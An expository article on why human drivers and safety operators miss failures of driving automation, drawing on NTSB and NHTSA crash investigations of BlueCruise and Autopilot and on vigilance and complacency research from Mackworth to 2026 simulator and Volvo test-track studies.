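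On February 24, 2024, a driver in San Antonio, Texas, was following directions to a charging station at about 75 mph when his car hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of a lit, straight and nearly empty highway. In the last 5 seconds he looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. Each look toward the navigation screen lasted 1 to 1.6 seconds. The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

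The driver received alerts to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. The system issues an alert only after the driver has looked away for at least 5 seconds, so before the second alert he had been looking away since at least 13 seconds before impact. The Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. In total, he could have watched the road for at most about 3.4 of the last 13 seconds. The second alert came nearly 900 feet before impact, about three times the distance needed to stop. The car sent its last data 6 seconds before impact, probably because he had just looked up. If so, the alert got him to look up, but he still did not respond to the Honda.

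The NTSB's account of how drivers recognize a stopped car at night suggests why. On an empty road, the main cue is looming, the growth of the car's image as the driver approaches. The image doubles each time the distance halves. At 75 mph, going from 1,300 feet to 650 takes about 6 seconds, and the next halving takes 3. During a 0.2-second glance 3 seconds before impact, the image grows by only about 7 percent. A driver who glances up that briefly may see the car without seeing that it is stopped.

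In the Philadelphia crash on March 3, 2024, a driver hit a parked Hyundai at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The Hyundai's driver had stopped to help someone whose Toyota had broken down, and both men died. Her car's camera system recorded her eyes on the road, with high confidence, for all of the last 5 seconds before impact. But a still image taken 2 seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that the object was probably a phone, and that the system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at something held between her and the road. She had received one alert, 26 seconds before impact.

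The evidence about her attention is weaker than in the Mountain View crash, since investigators never obtained the phone. She had also been drinking. A hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per deciliter in her blood serum three and a half hours after the crash, and a separate test found cannabis. The NTSB blamed both impairment and distraction, and attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. But drunk drivers hit parked cars without any automation, and it isn't clear how much BlueCruise contributed beyond holding the speed she had chosen.

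In both crashes the driver was the only real safeguard. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and needless braking endangers the traffic behind. Uber gave a similar reason for suppressing automatic braking in Tempe. Ford's separate emergency braking system can work at that speed, but Ford told investigators it would not expect the system to activate in such conditions. The owner's manual doesn't mention the 65 mph rule. A driver who had watched the car slow behind moving traffic for thousands of miles could reasonably have expected it to slow for the Honda too.

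The NTSB published its final report on March 31, 2026. The agency asked Ford to make the camera system add up repeated short distractions and recognize a phone held in the driver's line of sight, and asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. Ford's statement is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which is mostly about things the system did as designed. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in spring 2026 that the case had no trial date.

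### The federal defect investigations

The NTSB can only make recommendations, while NHTSA can force a recall. NHTSA's defects office investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed the inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. It noted that most crashes give a driver less than 3 seconds to detect and react to the danger. In 2020 the NTSB criticized the office for not thoroughly examining how much drivers were misusing Autopilot or whether Tesla's monitoring kept them engaged.

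NHTSA opened a much larger investigation in 2021 and closed it in April 2024, after Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the alerts. The agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside about half, for example because data were missing or another driver had caused the crash, which left 467. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency identified 59 crashes in which the hazard would have been visible for at least 5 seconds, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least 10.

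A car at highway speed travels about a thousand feet in ten seconds, so slow reactions can't explain those 19 crashes. Either the driver was not looking, or saw the hazard and trusted the car to deal with it. The figures suggest that the NTSB's cases were not isolated incidents. However, the file does not include failures that drivers corrected, so 45 percent (211 of 467) is not the share of all Autopilot failures in which the driver was inattentive.

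NHTSA has also opened investigations of Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles city streets but still requires the driver to watch the road. One, opened in October 2024, followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or broke other traffic laws. Both start from the car's errors, so they are less directly relevant to driver attention than the Autopilot inquiry was. WardsAuto reported that the agency's defects office also opened an investigation of BlueCruise. Thomas Chapman, a member of the NTSB's board, nevertheless accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance, the reporter David Shepardson wrote.

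### Owners and paid operators

| Crash | What the automation did | What the driver was doing | Warning of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Continued toward a truck crossing the road | Not watching the road; activity unknown | None |
| Culver City, 2018 | Sped up toward a parked fire truck | Not watching the road | 0.49 seconds before impact |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Steered out of its lane and sped up toward a barrier | Probably playing a phone game | None |
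| San Antonio, 2024 | Held about 75 mph toward a stopped car | Mostly looking at the navigation screen | None recorded |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Held about 72 mph toward two stopped cars | Impaired, and probably looking at a phone | At most 0.2 seconds before impact |

In all five crashes, any warning of the hazard came too late for the driver to use, so these were in effect unannounced failures, like the one in Tempe. The earlier alerts were about the driver's hands or eyes, and the car would have given them even on an empty road.

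The lapses were also similar in length to the one in Tempe, at least where investigators could measure them. The San Antonio driver looked away for most of 13 seconds, and the Mountain View driver took no action for nearly 6 seconds, both longer than a glance at a mirror.

Paid operators should have some advantages over owners. A company can keep a drunk operator out of the car, whereas BlueCruise's camera was not built to detect impairment. An operator who saw the car swerve at the Mountain View gore would have logged it, and engineers could have fixed the software or changed the route before the next drive. The owner could only tell his friends and keep his hands on the wheel. Companies can also brief operators on weaknesses like Ford's 65 mph rule, as AVSC recommends, and they can ban phones and check their own video. Apple, which had supplied the Mountain View driver's phone, had no policy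 on using one while driving.

However, Uber also had a phone ban and a camera, and its managers seldom watched the video. Without that supervision, an operator is in some ways worse off than the Ford drivers, whose cars at least alerted them to look up. The Mountain View driver's commute was also fairly similar to an operator's test loop, since both involved driving the same road in the same car several days a week.

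### Why crash reports cannot give a rate

Crash investigations leave out the system failures that drivers catch in time, so they cannot show how often drivers miss one. Ten reports of missed failures could come from 20 failures, of which drivers missed half, or from 100,000, of which they missed one in ten thousand. The reports would look the same in both cases, although the miss probability differs by a factor of 5,000.

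Crash files also make long lapses of attention look more common than they are. Suppose drivers spend 5 percent of their time in long looks away from the road, and the automation fails 10,000 times at random moments. About 500 failures happen during a long look, and drivers miss half of them, or 250. Drivers are watching during the other 9,500 and miss one in a thousand, or about 10. Investigators would then find a long look in 96 percent of the resulting crashes, although drivers were attentive 95 percent of the time.

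Even crashes are not consistently reported to investigators. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. The NTSB had heard of that crash only because a state police officer asked whether it knew anything about BlueCruise. Ford's wireless data did not show whether an airbag had gone off. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 driver-assistance crashes to NHTSA, at least 16 of which it learned about from the driver or the driver's representative. A count that depends on drivers coming forward is likely to be too low by an unknown amount.

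For the same reason, these investigations can't establish how much of the inattention the automation caused. A federal survey that the NTSB cites found that 9.7 percent of American drivers were using a phone at a typical daylight moment in 2018, most of them presumably in cars that could not steer themselves. Some crashes on Autopilot would therefore involve phones even if Autopilot had no effect on phone use. Measuring an effect would require comparing the same or similar drivers with the automation on and off.

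The BlueCruise crashes allow a limited version of such a comparison, because in each one another driver had just encountered the same stopped vehicle. In San Antonio, a woman driving a Chevrolet without cruise control changed lanes around the Honda and said she had not needed to jerk the wheel. In Philadelphia, a driver swerved past the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. Two drivers are far too few for a meaningful comparison, and investigators know about them only because somebody else crashed moments later. Similarly, the NTSB discovered the Mountain View driver's two successful corrections when it reviewed a month of his data after his death.

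## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable machines

Laboratory researchers can measure the share of failures that people miss, which crash reports don't show, because they count every failure, caught or missed. A wartime problem with radar prompted the first such experiments.

### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published his results in 1948.

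Mackworth's participants watched a 6-inch pointer move around a blank white dial, one small step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which they had to report. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, an average of one every 100 seconds. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. Both could be right if the skips were bunched.

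*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council review chapter, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more gradually for the rest of a two-hour session. Later experimenters found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

Shalev calls the 10 percent decline in the clock test drastic. The word seems strong for the drop in detections, but misses matter more here. If an observer goes from catching 90 percent of signals to 80 percent, misses double even though detections fall by only a ninth.

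Mackworth also tried giving people a 30-minute break after the first half hour, and their performance recovered fully. AVSC suggests a break for safety operators after two hours of automated driving, long after the decline in the clock test was over. Participants who also had to listen for a telephone message did worse overall, but improved sharply when the message came, an hour in, and encouraged them to try harder. Others watched a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to expect more signals in that zone, but the warning made no difference.

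### The complacency experiments

The people watching Mackworth's clock had to find every signal themselves, whereas a safety operator backs up a machine that finds nearly all of them. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America set up an experiment closer to the safety operator's situation.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what is probably the first experiment, which had 24 adult participants aged 19 to 43.

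Each participant did two jobs by hand, keeping a moving target centered with a joystick and keeping two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off. A third job, watching four gauges, was automated. Sixteen times in every 10 minutes, a fault shifted the pointer on one of the gauges away from the center. Usually the automation lit a red warning and corrected the fault within 4 seconds. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

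The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for half of this group and 9 of every 16 for the other half, leaving the rest to the participant. For the others, reliability switched between these two levels every 10 minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions, and the researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes without telling the participants.

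In the first 10 minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later 10-minute block, the people with changing automation caught significantly more of the faults the automation missed. Their detection rate rose above 80 percent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. When the automation stopped working altogether, the group with constant automation improved but never caught up.

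Parasuraman and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The two groups had been equally good at watching the gauges by hand, and they responded equally fast. They also did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the constant group had not neglected the gauges to do better on those tasks. The researchers based their own explanation on the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and that routine then reinforces the view. On this account, automation that keeps changing prevents people from settling on such a view.

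The level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People with 2 faults to catch in a 10-minute block did about as badly as people with 7, which surprised the researchers. But the comparison was weak, because each subgroup had only six people if they were equal in size, and anyone with 2 faults per block could score only 0, 50 or 100 percent in it.

In the experiment where watching the gauges was their only job, people were very good at catching the faults the automation missed, whether or not its reliability changed. So reliable automation led people to miss failures only when they also had another task.

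Robert Molloy and Parasuraman later ran an experiment in which the machine failed only once, either early or late in a session. They reported in 1996 that people were more likely to miss the failure when it came late. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to conditions in a test car, where a dangerous failure may come once in months.

In another experiment in the 1992 report, the automation ran one of the three tasks with occasional small errors, such as letting the target drift slowly. When asked afterwards what they had noticed, participants reported 50 percent of the errors in tracking, 40 percent in watching the gauges and 25 percent in managing the fuel. These figures may understate what people noticed at the time, because they depend on memory and the researchers did not ask after every block, so that people would not go looking for errors.

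### Why people miss rare failures

In vigilance studies, people detect signals more accurately and quickly when signals are frequent. They also carry expectations from one session to the next. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals did better than those trained with rare ones, regardless of the signal rate in the test that followed. These results support staging many faults when training safety operators, although months of uneventful driving could erode the advantage.

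Signal detection theory explains part of this by separating two reasons for missing a signal. A person may be unable to tell the signal from the background, or may be able to tell them apart but want stronger evidence before responding. Sensitivity, written d′, is calculated from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose an observer begins a session with an 80 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. An hour later the hit rate has fallen to 64 percent and the false-alarm rate to 4 percent, so d′ is 0.36 + 1.75, still about 2.1. The observer can see the signals as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them.

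Many vigilance decrements are of this kind, and they may reflect people correctly learning that signals are rare. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding conditions, such as when signals are hard to tell from the background or events come quickly. A pedestrian in dark clothing at night may well be hard to tell from the background.

The same reasoning applies to an operator who has seen the hazard and must judge whether the car will respond. Suppose the car is a little late to brake for a stopped truck, and that this delay is 50 times as likely when the software has failed as when it is working. If the software fails on one approach in 10, the odds that it has failed this time are 50 to 9, or about 85 percent. If it fails on one approach in 10,000, the odds are 50 to 9,999, or about half of 1 percent. An operator who brakes only when a failure is likely will therefore brake in the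 first case but not in the second, even though the car behaves identically in both.

Waiting would still be a mistake. At those odds, braking makes sense if a missed failure is more than about 200 times as bad as a needless intervention, and hitting a truck is far worse than that. But operators see the consequences of needless interventions every day, in spoiled tests and annoyed engineers, and may never see those of a missed failure. Uber's instruction to intervene only when a collision was imminent gave its operators another reason to wait.

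### Depletion, underload and sampling

Psychologists disagree about why people stop noticing signals. Some hold that paying attention is hard work and uses up a limited capacity, which rest restores. This fits well with the clock test, in which people recovered fully after a break. It also fits well with the finding that people do worse when they have more background events to inspect each minute, even if the proportion of signals stays the same.

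*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) draws on neurochemistry and on studies in aviation, medicine and security to argue that continuous, perfect vigilance is impossible, and that expertise and motivation do not prevent rapid decline. A test fleet needs to know how far operators fall short of perfect vigilance and how soon, and the older evidence on that is less uniform. In experiments by Adams and his associates, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. When Jerison gave people three displays, their performance declined from the first signal. Reviewing these results, *Vigilance and Target Detection* acknowledges that researchers can make the decline larger or make it disappear by changing the complexity of the task. Shalev adds that nobody has established whether declines within minutes and declines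 within an hour are the same phenomenon.

Performance also jumped after Mackworth's telephone message, and a phone call shouldn't restore a depleted capacity. The jump suggests that people had attention to spare and were not using it.

That observation favors the underload explanation, which holds that people's minds wander because the task demands too little. Some experimenters have reduced or eliminated the decrement by making a task more mentally demanding, as this explanation predicts, though Loeb and colleagues found that even a moderate further increase in demand brought the decrement back. But underload fits poorly with the complacency experiments, in which people missed failures when they were busy with a joystick and fuel pumps and caught them when they had almost nothing to do.

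The third explanation is that people sample. They cannot look at everything at once, so they look less often at a reliable machine, where little is likely to happen. This explains the role of competing tasks without assuming any failure of attention. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, concluded that even a person who follows the best possible strategy will miss some failures while looking at another instrument. A missed failure therefore proves complacency only if the person looked less often than the best strategy requires, and experimenters who count only missed failures have not shown that.

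A short calculation shows what the best strategy might be. Suppose failures come at random at a rate of λ per second and remain correctable for w seconds. Catching one is worth V, and each look costs c in attention taken from other work. Someone who looks once every T seconds, where T is at least w, catches a fraction w/T of the failures. The net gain per second is:

λV(w/T) − c/T = (λVw − c)/T

If λVw is greater than c, the gain grows as T shrinks to w, but looking more often than that catches no more faults. If λVw is less than c, the best policy is never to look. The failure rate therefore determines whether watching is worthwhile, but not how often to look once it is. In the gauge task w was 10 seconds, so anyone for whom watching was worthwhile should have looked every 10 seconds, whether there were 2 faults to catch or 7.

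*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used a fuller model of the same kind of simulation and similarly found that the best sampling strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the best strategy would have allowed, which answers part of Moray and Inagaki's objection. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The authors took this as evidence against complacency as the cause of the inefficiency.

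Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey defend the concept of complacency in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They explain it by how people divide their attention when manual tasks compete with an automated one. On this view, researchers can measure complacency instead of inferring an attitude from a mistake. The review also concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

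The reply is reasonable, but it concedes much of the point. If complacency means looking at the automation too seldom, researchers have to define how often is enough and record where people look. A minimum is easy to state for a road, at least. An operator in Tempe had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, so no sensible schedule would have allowed Vasquez to look away from the road for 26.5 seconds. Her lapse meets Moray and Inagaki's standard for complacency, although most laboratory misses may not.

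### An operator on a familiar route

The explanations lead to different expectations about an operator who drives the same loop all day.

| | Depleted attention | Underload | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do misses increase? | As time since the last break grows | On quiet, easy stretches | As laps without a failure add up |
| Effect of a break | Restores performance | Helps briefly, if at all | Little or none |
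| Effect of heavy traffic | More misses, sooner | Fewer misses | Depends on whether the car has failed in traffic before |
| Effect of a recent failure | Little | Wakes the operator up for a while | More looks at the road, above all near the same spot |

Sampling also predicts that operators will trust their own experience too much. If one lap in 24 contained a dangerous failure, an operator would have about a 5 percent chance of driving 72 laps without one. An operator with that record might reasonably feel that the route is safe, and one who takes λ to be nearly zero in the calculation above will conclude that watching isn't worth the trouble.

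The crashes do not fit neatly into any one column. Vasquez started her show before she reached the public road, which suggests that her long run of uneventful laps, rather than depletion, explains her inattention. The Mountain View crash is hard to explain by sampling, because a driver who was sampling sensibly and had corrected the same swerve four days earlier would have put the phone down for that half mile.

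Sampling probably best explains the phone problem, because the laboratory effect depended on competing tasks. Depletion has better support as a reason for breaks. A company that schedules more breaks but leaves a phone or tablet within the operator's view would be addressing depletion but not the competing task.

### From gauges to test cars

The automation in these experiments failed far more often than a test car's. Even in the "high" reliability condition, people had 2 failures to catch every 10 minutes, or 12 an hour. At an average of 25 mph, the reported 13 miles between interventions in Uber's cars equals about two interventions an hour, and Google's 80,000 miles equals one every 3,200 hours. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to matter at reliabilities between 99 and 100 percent too. But even at 99 percent, the automation in their simulation would have missed about one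 fault an hour, which is still far more than in a good test car. People tend to miss more signals when signals are rarer, which suggests that operators of good test cars do worse than the people in these experiments, but the experiments don't show how much worse.

The sessions were also short, totaling two hours over four sittings. That is enough time to detect a decline that takes half an hour, but not to show what happens late in a shift or after months on the job.

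Experiments with a simulated gauge could either understate or overstate how often operators miss problems on the road. The fault in the simulation lasted up to 10 seconds and always looked much the same, whereas an operator may have 2 seconds and has to judge what the car is about to do. People detect longer signals better, with gains up to about 4 seconds, so the shorter time in a car should make detection worse. But a street has more to look at than a gauge, and operators have years of practice at noticing brake lights and pedestrians. Fisk and Schneider found in 1981 that the decrement disappeared once several hundred training trials had made detection automatic. That is encouraging for familiar hazards, but less so for the unusual mistakes of new software, which operators may never have seen.

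Software updates may unintentionally help operators stay alert, because a car that behaves differently after each release resembles the changing automation that kept participants alert. However, Parasuraman's team changed the automation every 10 minutes, while a company may update its software every few weeks. Any benefit should fade as each release changes the car's behavior less.

Detection declined among the wartime radar crews as well as among laboratory volunteers, who risk nothing by missing a fault. It is still fair to expect a person in a moving car to take more care than the volunteers.

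The most hopeful result for test fleets is that people monitored gauges well when that was their only job. A safety operator with no phone and no notes to type is closer to that condition than to the one that added a joystick and fuel pumps. But those participants had faults to catch every few minutes, and Mackworth's participants missed signals even though they had no other task, apart from the few with a telephone or a second display. Researchers have since staged failures in simulators and on test tracks, where the person sits behind a wheel and the hazard is in the road.

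## Driving experiments in which the automation fails without warning

The people whom researchers have tested with unannounced failures, in simulators and on test tracks, have mostly been students and employees with ordinary licenses.

### Spotting hazards for 40 minutes

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether drivers of automated vehicles also show the vigilance decrement. Twenty-two young adults spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself. The automation could not detect vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections, so the participants watched for them and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one.

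Participants monitoring an automated vehicle detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning and tended to respond more slowly, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They also described the monitoring as difficult and stressful, although they only had to watch and press a button.

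The same team then tested 60 students with driver's licenses using nearly the same procedure, as Rice University announced in *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). The simulated car traveled at 60 mph along a straight road in fog. Every 2 or 4 seconds, a stopped car appeared 175 feet ahead for a third of a second. About one in 19 was dangerous, with its front end sticking 15 inches into the lane. Over 40 minutes, there were 64 dangerous cars at the faster rate, or one every 38 seconds, and 32 at the slower rate, or one every 75 seconds.

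The students detected fewer hazards in the second 10 minutes than in the first, and then detection roughly leveled off, much as it did with Mackworth's clock. From start to finish, detection fell by 6 percent in the easiest version of the task and 20 percent in the hardest. The students also caught fewer hazards throughout when cars came faster or when the side of the next hazard was unpredictable.

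Part of this decline may come from the practice drive, in which one car in ten was dangerous. Students used to that rate may have become more reluctant to press the button in the main drive. Their false alarms did fall along with their detections, but so did their sensitivity. In the 2018 experiment, false alarms stayed level while detections fell, which also indicates a loss of sensitivity.

These drives resemble the clock test more than driving. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on vigilance at the wheel and found little overlap between the tasks researchers gave drivers and the well-known vigilance decrement. On the foggy road in the student experiment, for example, nobody could have stopped for a car that appeared at 175 feet, because even hard braking from 60 mph takes about 180 feet. Button presses measured whether people noticed a hazard, but not whether they would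 have correctly judged what the automation would do and acted in time.

### Automated and manual driving compared

People also tire when they drive themselves, so a decline over 40 minutes is not necessarily due to automation. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) compared automated with manual driving, which their earlier experiments had not done. According to *Mind the road*, drivers got worse at spotting hazards over time in the automated car but not in manual driving.

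*Mind the road* reports its own experiment, also in a simulator, which found a weaker version of the same pattern. Neither time nor the type of driving significantly changed how fast people responded to hazards, but their responses slowed slightly over time with the automation on and stayed about the same when they drove by hand. The researchers suggest that steering keeps people engaged, although people driving by hand held their lane position less steadily as the drive went on.

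People seem to be poor judges of this effect in themselves. In a simulator experiment described in Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, people drove about six kilometers with or without automation. Those with automation rated their awareness of the situation higher, yet they traveled farther before reacting to hazards. This was true of both predictable hazards, such as a car with its turn signal on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. If operators are similar, supervisors will not learn much by asking them whether they are still alert.

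### The Volvo test-track experiments

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues used a real car and put a physical object in its path. They recruited 106 Volvo employees, excluding anyone who worked as a test driver or helped develop driving automation. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90, the model Uber used in Tempe, while it followed another car around a rural test track in Sweden at about 43 mph. There was no other traffic, and special software made the car drive almost perfectly.

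After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car. The object had been visible briefly in a curve, 14 seconds ahead, before the lead car hid it again. It came into full view about 3 seconds before the test car would reach it. The researchers varied what they told the drivers and how they reminded them to pay attention.

| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | What the test car did | Outcome |
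|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief and general | None | Braked by itself | 6 steered away, only 1 of them before the car braked |
| 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duty | To watch the road | Nothing | 5 hit the object |
| 30 | Half-hour class with videos | To watch the road | Nothing | 7 hit the object |
| 30 | Half-hour class with videos | To watch the road and hold the wheel | Nothing | 9 hit the object |

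Without reminders, 11 of 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time. One looked at the center of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the lead car swerved. In the next group, a researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a reminder whenever the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds. Nobody in that group looked away for longer than 8 seconds.

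Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers who had reminders (28 percent) hit the bag or the inflatable car. Holding the wheel did not help. The group with hands-on reminders crashed slightly more often than the group without them, though the difference was well within chance. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on group had their hands on the wheel in the seconds before the collision.

Experiencing an earlier failure did not protect drivers either. Halfway through the drive, the 16 drivers with the manual felt the car drift slowly into the next lane, and 6 of them did nothing until it steered back by itself 8 to 18 seconds later. Fifteen minutes after the drift, 5 of the 16 hit the garbage bag. The 6 who waited may even have learned from the drift that the car would correct its own mistakes.

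The 28 percent is probably too high for real traffic. Everyone knew they were in an experiment, and two researchers rode along, one of them as a backup safety driver. Some of the people who hit the bag said that hitting it probably would not have been dangerous. Victor and colleagues say they cannot tell whether drivers would do the same on a public road.

### Why watching the road is not enough

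Victor and colleagues argue that the drivers who crashed were paying attention but expected the car to deal with the object. Of the 16 who crashed after taking the class, 11 said they had realized too late that they needed to act. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go around it. Across the groups with reminders, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not crash.

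The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag in front of two researchers has a reason to say they trusted the car. But an overly trusting driver would probably also wait to see whether the car brakes, which leaves little time to react. At 43 mph, the car covers about 190 feet in the 3 seconds after the object appears and needs about 95 feet to stop, so the driver has 1.5 seconds to start braking. The cars that braked by themselves did so 2 seconds before impact. A driver who waited until then would have only half a second left to start braking.

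Some drivers may also have looked at the object without noticing it. Of the 16 who crashed after the class, 6 said they had not noticed the object until the lead car swerved, and another was unsure, although all 7 had been looking toward it when it was first visible in the curve. Failure to notice something in plain view is well documented, so wrong expectations may not explain every crash.

Of the 60 drivers who took the class, about 9 looked away at some point in the last 5 seconds, and 6 of those crashed. Of the other 51, who watched the road throughout, 10 crashed. Drivers who looked away were therefore much more likely to crash, but most of the crashes involved drivers who never looked away. The abstract's statement that the drivers crashed "with their eyes on the conflict object" wrongly makes gaze sound irrelevant.

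A company that judges its operators only by where they look could therefore badly underestimate its miss probability. Suppose cameras show that operators watch the road 95 percent of the time. If they miss every failure that begins while they are looking away and no others, the miss probability is 5 percent. If they also fail to act on one in five of the failures they are looking at, as the Volvo drivers did, it rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24 percent. No one knows how often trained operators fail to act on failures they are looking at. Looking away would cause most of the misses in this example only if that rate were below about one in 20.

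Drivers may find it easier to notice an obvious obstacle straight ahead than to judge whether the car will avoid it. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), people worked on visual tasks of various lengths, then saw a road scene and pressed a button if it contained a hazard. The time they had spent looking away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard. The researchers concluded that such hazards capture attention automatically. But participants did not have to decide whether the car would cope with the hazard, which is the judgment the Volvo drivers got wrong.

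*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of cars that malfunctioned on the way into a curve, concludes that people are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to recognize danger by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing. It recommends that the car warn the driver before the curve. This is sensible for a limit that the system knows about, but the system cannot warn the driver about a pedestrian it has failed to detect.

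### Experiments from 2026

The instructions in a Dutch simulator experiment resembled those given to safety operators. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) told 24 drivers that the automation was still in development and might cause collisions, and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely. In each of eight automated drives, the car steered toward a motorcyclist it had supposedly failed to detect.

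The failures came far too often to test vigilance, since each drive lasted less than two minutes and always contained one. The study is more informative about the last step of an intervention, when the driver takes over the steering. In some drives, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied a slight force to the wheel. In others, it kept steering, and the driver had to work against it. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them, and they said the car's resistance reduced their control. George and colleagues offer these results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as findings about drivers in general.

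In Los Angeles, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a less obvious failure in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*: a simulated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, sometimes with a visual warning to the driver and sometimes without. The 50 people with usable data each experienced both versions in light and heavy traffic. They trusted automated driving less after the session than before, and their trust during it depended more on whether they got a warning than on the traffic.

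This suggests that staged failures could correct the kind of overconfidence Victor and colleagues describe. But the Los Angeles participants experienced four failures in quick succession and gave their final ratings right afterwards, whereas operators would have to stay wary for months. The drift on the Volvo track is a reason for doubt, because people there did not become wary enough for even 15 minutes.

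Another approach is to show drivers more of the information they need to judge the car. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested head-up displays designed to do this on 48 people in a simulator, where the automation failed without any alert. It reports that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation. A safety operator could benefit from knowing, for example, whether the software has detected the truck ahead, as long as reading the display does not become another distraction.

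### Would trained operators do better?

None of the participants in these experiments were working safety operators, and the Volvo researchers deliberately excluded test drivers. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), an interview study of 26 safety drivers, says that the group has been studied too little and that most research on people and automated cars takes place in laboratories or over short periods. No published experiment appears to have measured how often trained operators miss an unannounced failure.

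Companies already have the means to test how their safety operators respond when the automation fails without warning. AVSC recommends that companies inject faults into the car during closed-course training and test operators' awareness and attention there. A patent application, *APPARATUS AND METHOD FOR SAFETY DRIVER TRAINING*, describes how to automate this. The trainer selects faults, software introduces them while the car is driving itself, and a computer records the operator's response and calculates the reaction time. The application reports no results. Waymo says that it emphasizes continued training and assessment, and bases its view of the risks of inattention partly on observations from its own early testing.

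Training should help most with the problem that Victor and colleagues identified, because an operator who has repeatedly felt the car swerve toward a barrier has better reason to expect failure than someone who has watched a video about it. The Volvo class, held up to two weeks before the drive, used slides, videos and written material and included no practice at taking over. Among drivers who encountered the garbage bag, 8 of the 30 who had taken the class hit it, compared with 5 of the 16 who had only read the manual. The groups are too small to rule out a useful benefit from the class, but the results show no sign of a large one.

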